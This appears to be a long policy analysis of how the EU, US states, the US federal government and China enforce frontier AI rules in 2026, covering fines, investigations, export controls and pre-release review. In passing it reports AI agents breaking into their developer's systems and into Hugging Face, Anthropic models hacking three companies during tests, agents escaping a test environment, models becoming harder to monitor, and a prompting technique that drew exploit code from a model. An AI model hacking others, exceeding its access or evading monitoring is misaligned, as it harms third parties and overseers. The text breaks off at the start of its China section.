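In August, OpenAI asked California to widen its law by requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The proposal would define these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", the definition would include near misses, and it would not require anyone to be injured. But it covers only threats to third parties, so the agents' earlier takeover of OpenAI's own systems would not have counted until they threatened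 someone else's.

New York's regulator could write rules requiring reports of such cases, and California's Department of Technology could recommend a wider definition in its yearly review. The yearly incident reports in New York and Illinois must also include any recommended updates to the law, but the first aren't due until 2028 and 2029.

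## Investigations and penalties in the EU and the US states

When a developer breaks the AI Act, the European Commission can demand its records, test its model, order the model off the market and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In California, New York and Illinois, the state Attorney General can sue under the frontier AI laws for at most $1 million or $3 million per violation. By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions, and no authority had announced a fine under any of these laws.

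### The AI Office's powers

The mildest power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for the documents a developer had to draw up under the Act and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. Lawyers may answer on a company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

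According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can then test the model if the company's answers weren't enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. For example, a company might report that its model refused 99% of requests for help with a pathogen. If the transcripts don't show how hard the testers tried, the Office can run its own attacks on the model.

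Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) go further and let the European Commission ask for the weights, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers did, so that the developer can't learn the test questions. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, eight days after the Commission's powers did.

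The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the past twelve months. Many of the most experienced evaluators would have such ties. The ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably the only workable approach while so few people can do this work.

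The European Commission can then request three kinds of corrective measures, which are listed on its *Article 93* page. It can request that a company take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. It can request safeguards against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate".

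Oddly, the first measure does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk, and only the second expressly depends on an evaluation. Read literally, the text would allow the Commission to order a model off the market on less evidence than it needs to order better safeguards, though a court would almost certainly expect it to try the milder measure first. A company can also avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the case. The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks them.

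In an emergency, the procedural rules let the Commission impose interim measures before it has opened a case. These include an order that keeps a model off the market, which is the closest thing in the EU to a veto over a release. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

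The power to block releases may also be the easiest to challenge. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules on evaluations and on the procedure for fines, and a developer could argue that this power goes beyond both. The Commission would presumably reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

Fines are the last resort. Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, the maximum is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

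- It broke the Act's rules for general-purpose models.
- It failed to comply with a request for information, or gave a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer.
- It failed to carry out a corrective measure.
- It failed to give access for an evaluation.

The last three make obstruction expensive even when the model turns out to be safe. Stan (2026) likewise notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer is enough for a fine.

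Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. When setting the amount, the Commission considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the Commission has done so far

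Until its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic came under pressure to do the same with Mythos. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a Commission spokesperson promising that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

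The EU sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU.

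The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which a competition lawyer might misread. In EU competition cases, a company can't be fined for ignoring a "simple request", only for misleading the Commission, but Article 101 of the AI Act has no such exception.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These may be as useful as the formal requests, because the office can make better requests when it already knows what to look for.

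Incidents have taken up much of the Commission's attention. At the end of July, days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. A news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext quotes an EU official as saying both companies told the Commission before telling the public. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a blog post. If the official is right, that was not true of the Commission, though it may have been true of parliament.

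In November the Commission contacted both companies again. According to Uuk, it asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters because a developer may have justified a release partly by its ability to monitor what the model does, and would need to revise that justification if it could no longer do so reliably.

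No formal evaluation, corrective measure or fine has publicly followed. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to develop the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves.

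Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took almost two years to fine X after opening its case in December 2023, so four months without a fine isn't evidence of weakness. The Commission also seems willing to fine large technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI powers took effect at the end of a week in which the EU had imposed billions of euros in fines on such companies under other laws.

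Staff numbers are a better reason for doubt. The unit responsible had 36 people just before the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's assessment of one question at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Doing the same at fifteen developers at once would take 37 or 38 people, more than the whole unit. Outside experts can help, but someone in Brussels still has to choose and supervise them and defend their findings in court. For the next year or two, the Office will probably have to pick one or two cases and hope that other developers take note.

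### Who can sue in the three states

The state laws give enforcement to one official and attach a price list.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Each later violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million | Up to $3 million |
| Missing or false disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
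| Missing yearly audit | No such duty | No such duty | Same as other violations |
| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

California, New York and Illinois penalise a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits, fails to report an incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*; New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly). The amount depends on the severity of the violation. In New York and Illinois, the agency in charge can impose a daily penalty itself.

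Cities in California and Illinois can't fill the gap, because both states bar local governments from regulating frontier models. New York's law doesn't address local regulation, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out.

None of the penalty sections defines what counts as a single violation. Suppose a company promises to assess every new model for four risks and then releases three models without doing so. A court might count one violation for the broken promise, three for the releases or twelve for the missing assessments. In California the maximum penalty would be $1 million, $3 million or $12 million. In New York or Illinois it would be $1 million, $7 million or $34 million if every violation after the first counts as "subsequent" and so carries a higher maximum. A developer would argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if the company commits it after a court has found against it, which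 would keep the total much lower.

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws had penalties ten times larger. Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York's original RAISE Act set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which amendments reduced to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki. At the signing of the Illinois act, the state's Attorney General, Kwame Raoul, acknowledged that people could call the $3 million maximum too low, but he described it as a beginning, the law firm Fisher Phillips reports.

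None of the three penalty sections provides for a court order to stop a release, which would worry a developer more than any of these amounts. Gluck listed injunctions among New York's remedies in January 2026, but the amended section contains only money penalties. The state's Attorney General may not need an injunction clause, because New York's Executive Law already allows the office to seek an order against any business that repeatedly breaks the law. However, one bad release might not count as repeated.

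### California's investigation of OpenAI

California relied on more than SB 53 in its first public move against a frontier developer. In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subject broadly, as incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models. In November, the state sued the company over the hack, as Huo reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

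A subpoena can reach internal records that SB 53 does not require a developer to send to the state. The wider investigation can also proceed even though California had already said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

Bonta also had leverage from OpenAI's 2025 corporate restructuring. He was one of the officials who approved it, under a binding agreement that included security commitments. One was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report. If the committee never reviewed the research model that did most of the hacking, the state could ask whether OpenAI kept to the agreement. SB 53's $1 million cap covers only the violations listed in that law, so it probably wouldn't limit a claim under the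 agreement.

According to the same article, Bonta is monitoring whether AI companies comply with state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights. Penalties under some of these laws can exceed those under SB 53. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, but a court can count violations by the number of people affected, so 400 violations could bring $1 million in penalties.

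States without a frontier AI law can investigate too. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, alleging a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Earlier that month, a coalition of 15 states wrote to the company to demand transparency (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A developer that considers only California, New York and Illinois therefore underestimates how many officials can demand its records after something goes wrong. However, states mostly use these general powers after an incident, while the frontier laws are meant to make companies careful before one.

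### The Midas Project's complaint

The clearest test of California's SB 53 so far involves paperwork. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to satisfy the law. The company commits in it to assessing each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assigning a risk tier from one to three in each category. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these releases contain no risk tiers and no sections matching the four categories.

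OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices correspond to particular regulations.

This defence is fairly good for cyber offence. OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level under the older policy, so nobody can accuse it of hiding the danger, and the missing tier number looks like a technicality. The defence is much weaker for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk, according to the Midas Project. Loss of control is also one of the risks that SB 53 names, and OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test environment two months before Astra's release.

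OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, which would help it meet the duty to follow its framework. But if it did the loss-of-control assessments, it should have published the summaries that SB 53 requires at release. If it didn't do them, it seems to have broken its framework. Its best defense would be to show that other tests in the system cards amount to the same assessment.

Leaving out harmful manipulation may breach the Code of Practice, but probably not SB 53, which doesn't cover that risk.

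The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can seek the penalty in court. At one violation per release, OpenAI would face at most $3 million. Still, publication let an outsider with no special access compare OpenAI's framework with three system cards and find a gap. That would have been impossible if OpenAI had promised only to "consider" the risks.

### When a fine deters

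A fine deters a company that cares only about money when

chance of paying × size of the fine > gain from the breach

For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the largest EU fine would be 3% of turnover, or €600 million. If the developer could make an extra €100 million by skipping some safety tests and releasing a model early, the fine would deter it only if it put its chance of paying that maximum at more than about 17% (100/600).

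That is the most favourable case for the EU, because it assumes the maximum fine. If the company expects a quarter of the maximum, €150 million, the chance of being fined must exceed two in three. If it expects less than €100 million, it is better off even if the fine is certain. Delay also weakens the threat. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year would treat a €600 million fine due in three years as about €450 million today, which raises the required chance to 22%.

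The assumed gain may also be too small. A company with €20 billion in turnover takes in €100 million in less than two days. If a month's lead over a rival brought in €700 million of extra profit, the maximum fine wouldn't deter the company even if it were sure to pay.

On the same assumptions, and treating a dollar as roughly a euro, a single state penalty never deters a violation, because even if the fine is certain, the company loses $1 million and gains $100 million. California would have to prove 100 violations at the top rate to cancel the gain. New York or Illinois would need to prove 34, one at $1 million and 33 at $3 million.

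Most duties under the state laws cost far less than €100 million to meet. Suppose an incident report takes $20,000 of staff time. A 5% chance of a $1 million penalty for not filing has an expected cost of $50,000, so filing is cheaper. Penalties of this size can plausibly get companies to publish documents and submit forms. They fail when a company would have to hold back a valuable model to follow its framework, which is when the public most needs the company to follow it.

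### Costs that the calculation leaves out

Losing a market can cost more than a fine. If the developer in the example earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, its EU revenue is €4 billion a year, or €1 billion over a three-month suspension. The lost profit would be smaller, since the company would save some running costs and some customers would wait. But the loss would start at once, whereas a fine might come years later and then go to appeal.

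Unlike a fine, an interim order can prevent the early release and the €100 million gain from it, but only if the Commission learns of the problem in time. A signatory of the Code may send its model report as late as the day of release, so the warning would probably have to come from a whistleblower, an earlier request for information or the company's own forecast of what its next model could do.

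Court orders have a similar effect in the United States if a state can find a law that allows them. An order to keep a model offline until its developer finishes testing would take away most of what the developer hoped to gain by skipping the tests. Even an investigation that ends without a penalty burdens the developer, because engineers and executives have to spend weeks finding documents and answering questions.

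The hardest cost to estimate is the business a developer loses when its reputation suffers. A bank choosing between two similar models may avoid the one whose developer was just fined for ignoring its own safety tests. Losing a bank contract worth $5 million a year would cost the developer more than the highest single penalty in any of the three states. But customers can react only to what they know, and while the Illinois audits will be partly public, state incident reports stay confidential. A customer with no good alternative may also stay anyway, so reputation puts more pressure on a developer with close competitors than on one whose model is clearly the best available.

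## How the US federal government acts on frontier AI

Congress has passed no law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, so no federal statute requires a developer to write a safety framework, test a model or report an incident. The government relies on voluntary agreements and pledges, and on older powers that are binding on companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, and Anthropic's two newest models went offline worldwide.

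### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CSIS sees the name change as part of a wider retreat from the language of safety. CAISI's agreements with five developers provide for tests before release that focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

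The agreements give CAISI access to models but no power over what developers do with them. If its testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, they could warn the developer and other agencies, but no federal AI law would stop the developer from releasing the model. Cooperation also does not protect a developer from later federal orders. Anthropic spent the weeks before its June launch testing its safeguards with the US government and others, and three days after the launch the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign users.

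### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump tried to make early access routine with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking and to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early.

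The director of the NSA decides which models meet the federal threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights this choice because the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST. A developer can estimate from its own plans whether a model will cross the European or Californian compute threshold, but it has to ask the government whether the model meets the federal one. There is a fair argument for keeping the test questions secret, since a company that knew them could train its model to do badly on them. A test of hacking skill can also catch a small, dangerous model that falls below every compute threshold.

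The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model with dangerous skills in biology but mediocre ones in cybersecurity would not count as a covered model, although CAISI could still test it under its agreements.

The government's access period can also be short. It lasts "up to 30 days" and ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If partners were to get a model on 1 March 2027 and the public on 1 April, the government's access would start on 30 January at the earliest, and a developer that handed over the model on 28 February would still be within the order's terms. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*.

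This part of the order does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. The order's criminal provisions require the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. These provisions probably wouldn't cover a developer whose agents attacked another company unprompted, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face a month later, because the main federal computer crime statute generally punishes intentional access.

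### The export directive on Mythos and Fable

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and gave no specific details of the security concern. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

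The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly a company incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement covered Anthropic's own staff, so the company needed a licence to give access to a French engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, but not to a French colleague with a green card. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

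Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

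That evidence comes from the company with the most to gain from it, but the government has offered little in reply. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export control at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, although the State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences.

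The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos again, and the permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. The wording quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) shows that this exemption did not cover Fable. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the controls began, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

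In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. These commitments resemble duties in a risk management law, except that they apply to one company and came out of a negotiation.

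### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these provisions against every foreign person in every country.

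It is also doubtful that a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But users of Fable never see its weights, architecture or source code, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling access a release is a considerable stretch. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The letter depends on the department already having power over remote access. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress when the letter went out, would grant that power.

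The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation, training its own model on enough of Fable's answers. The essay responds by comparing Fable with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, but the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. On balance the critics have the better argument, though no court needs to accept it while judges remain reluctant to second-guess the government on national security.

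Legal doubts did little to help Anthropic that Friday evening. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The 2018 act allows fines of up to $1 million for a wilful violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. It also exempts export control decisions from most of the usual court challenges to federal agencies. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later the department lifted the controls, which let the government argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

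### Power without a risk standard

Being offline can cost a developer far more than a state penalty. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year and a third of that comes from the blocked models. Eighteen days offline would cost it up to

$20 billion × 1/3 × 18/365 ≈ $330 million

in sales, minus whatever customers spent on its other models in the meantime. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

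As risk management, though, the directive was crude. It barred a class of users without specifying what level of safeguards would have been sufficient, so other developers couldn't learn from it how to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear technical standards. The company also objects that nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses. That objection is serious, because a rule against every bypass would block nearly every release.

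Export controls don't address every risk either. Barring foreigners from access to a model does nothing if the model escapes control on its developer's own servers. The export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so a developer that had published its model's weights would have a good defence.

Even so, other companies took notice. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process in the June order.

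### The unpublished access framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, and the White House decided not to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out. Companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The text was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. A start-up that wasn't invited therefore can't read the terms it may have to meet, and outsiders can't tell whether participants have kept to them.

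Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that officials told the companies open-weight models would stay outside this round of testing. This gap is strange, because a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. Gao also reports that no single office was in charge, and that some participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. Five Democratic senators had written to the White House to ask what standards it used to assess models and what had justified the export controls on Anthropic.

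Gao also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who calls the result a soft compliance system. In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The GPT-5.6 release supports her view, though one case can't show how the government would treat a developer that refused.

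### The Joint Commitment

At the end of September, after the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic, Trump met the heads of the leading companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They promised to set up internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems. They also agreed to outside assessments and to have an independent board committee review reports on the controls.

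On paper this goes further than SB 53, which only requires a developer to disclose whether it uses outside assessors. But the White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions open.

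A company can make such a pledge enforceable by making public claims about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and a developer that advertised independent audits it had never commissioned would be an obvious target. The FTC's first case against a company usually ends in an order, with fines only if the company later breaks it. Duball notes that Trump did not include the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. California's Attorney General might act sooner, using SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The Attorney General could also enforce the parts of the pledge on catastrophic risk if a large developer copied them into its safety framework.

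The five questions about how binding a rule is give very different answers for these federal measures.

| | CAISI agreements | June order and access framework | Joint Commitment | Export directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it law? | No statute requires one | The order binds agencies, not developers | No | Yes, on a disputed legal basis |
| Is the duty specific? | Access for tests before release | Up to 30 days' access; secret threshold | Broad principles | No foreign access without a licence |
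| Does an outsider check? | CAISI | Federal agencies | Outside assessors, if companies keep the promise | Commerce Department |
| What does a breach cost? | No set penalty | No set penalty, but a risk of export controls | No announced penalty | Lost sales if obeyed; criminal penalties if not |
| Who can easily withdraw? | Probably either side | The president or the developer | The companies | Only the government |

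### Why an executive order can't void state law

The administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules. According to CSIS, an executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and set out possible funding restrictions for states with "onerous AI laws". Gao adds that the order directed the Commerce Department to list such laws. All three state frontier laws remain on the books, and New York's amendments and the whole Illinois act came after the order.

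The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but federal law here means mainly the Constitution itself, treaties and statutes passed by Congress. Congress can preempt, or override, state law explicitly, with a clause that forbids states to regulate a subject, or by implication. Preemption is implied when a company can't obey both laws, when the state law obstructs the federal one, or when Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room.

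An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can displace state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. An agency's regulations can sometimes displace state law too, but only within the powers Congress gave the agency. This is why the Action Plan asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfere with the commission's existing authority.

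There is little federal law for SB 53 to conflict with. A developer can easily publish a safety framework in California and give the NSA early access to a model. If anything, the June order makes the government's case harder, because a voluntary scheme that disclaims any licensing power leaves states plenty of room for compulsory rules.

The task force therefore has to persuade a judge. It could argue that a state law burdens trade between states too heavily, or that forcing companies to publish their views on risk violates their right to free speech. The Justice Department has already joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law, according to Pillsbury (2026). That law doesn't address frontier risk. It deals with discrimination by algorithms, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A ruling based on how the Colorado law defines discrimination would not affect SB 53, but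 a broad ruling against compulsory disclosure could threaten the core of all three frontier laws.

Threatening to withhold federal money is a weaker legal tool but might work faster. An agency generally can't attach conditions to that money that Congress didn't authorise. If an agency withheld a $100 million grant until California repealed SB 53, the state could sue, and developers would still have to obey SB 53 during the case. But a state short of money might compromise instead, and legislators elsewhere might drop a bill to avoid a similar dispute.

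### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can reliably replace the state laws with a national rule. In its first attempt, in 2025, lawmakers considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation as part of a large budget bill, then dropped it. Later proposals would combine preemption with some federal rules, but they differ considerably in how much they would require of developers.

| Proposal | What it would require | Effect on state AI laws | Stage |
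|---|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | A light national framework | Preempts burdensome laws, existing and future | Recommendations to Congress |
| Bipartisan draft, about the start of June 2026 | A federal AI governance framework | Preempts certain laws temporarily | Discussion draft |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | A duty of care; government power to block unsafe models | Overrides them | Under negotiation, with no text published by mid-September |

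Members of the House have also introduced a bipartisan FRONTIER Act, according to Gao.

The Senate draft would change the most. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

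Unlike SB 53, a duty of care would let a court find a developer careless even if it had followed its own safety framework. The power to block a model would also give the government a lawful, reviewable way to do what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic by letter.

Three senators are leading the talks: John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They disagree about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Who runs the tests matters for enforcement, because a government that relies on the developer's own results will struggle to justify to a court its decision to block a model.

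The negotiators haven't published the wording that would determine how much authority the states lose. Congress could set a minimum standard and let states add to it, or set a single standard and forbid additions. If it chose a single standard without an audit requirement, developers might never face the Illinois audits due to start in 2028. Anthropic opposes displacing the state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong, while OpenAI wants one national standard.

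By the autumn, all of these proposals faced obstacles. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles that a House AI task force had proposed earlier. The Congress elected in the November 2026 midterms takes office on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

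## How China controls AI services before release

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public normally has to clear it with a regulator first. The EU and the three US states have no such requirement. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also polices online speech, and it looks mostly at the content of a model's answers. No binding Chinese rule yet requires a developer to test whether a model could help make a weapon, attack computer networks or escape human control. Officials and companies both moved toward such testing in the second half of 2026.

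### What triggers a review

The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. The "provider" is the company that offers the service, even if another company trained the model.

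Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and make a filing. The Measures don't define that phrase. A general chatbot that millions of people can ask about the news plainly qualifies, while a tool that turns engineers' sketches into parts lists probably doesn't. A company in doubt has good reason to file, because the regulator decides what the phrase means.

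An app that calls another company's already filed model through an API only has to register with the local branch of the regulator, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

In practice, the regulator reviews generative AI services before they open, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the assessment as one that providers must pass before deployment. Under the written rules, however, filing isn't a licence. Article 17 doesn't mention approval, and the older rules on algorithm filing let a company file up to ten working days after launch.

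### The tests and the dossier

A company in China that wants to open a chatbot built on its own model first does its own safety testing. Since 2024, companies have tested against *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. The committee's work led to a national standard in 2025, GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so departing from it is not in itself illegal, but a company that ignores it risks having its filing rejected.

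The 2024 document covers the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures, and it sets pass marks:

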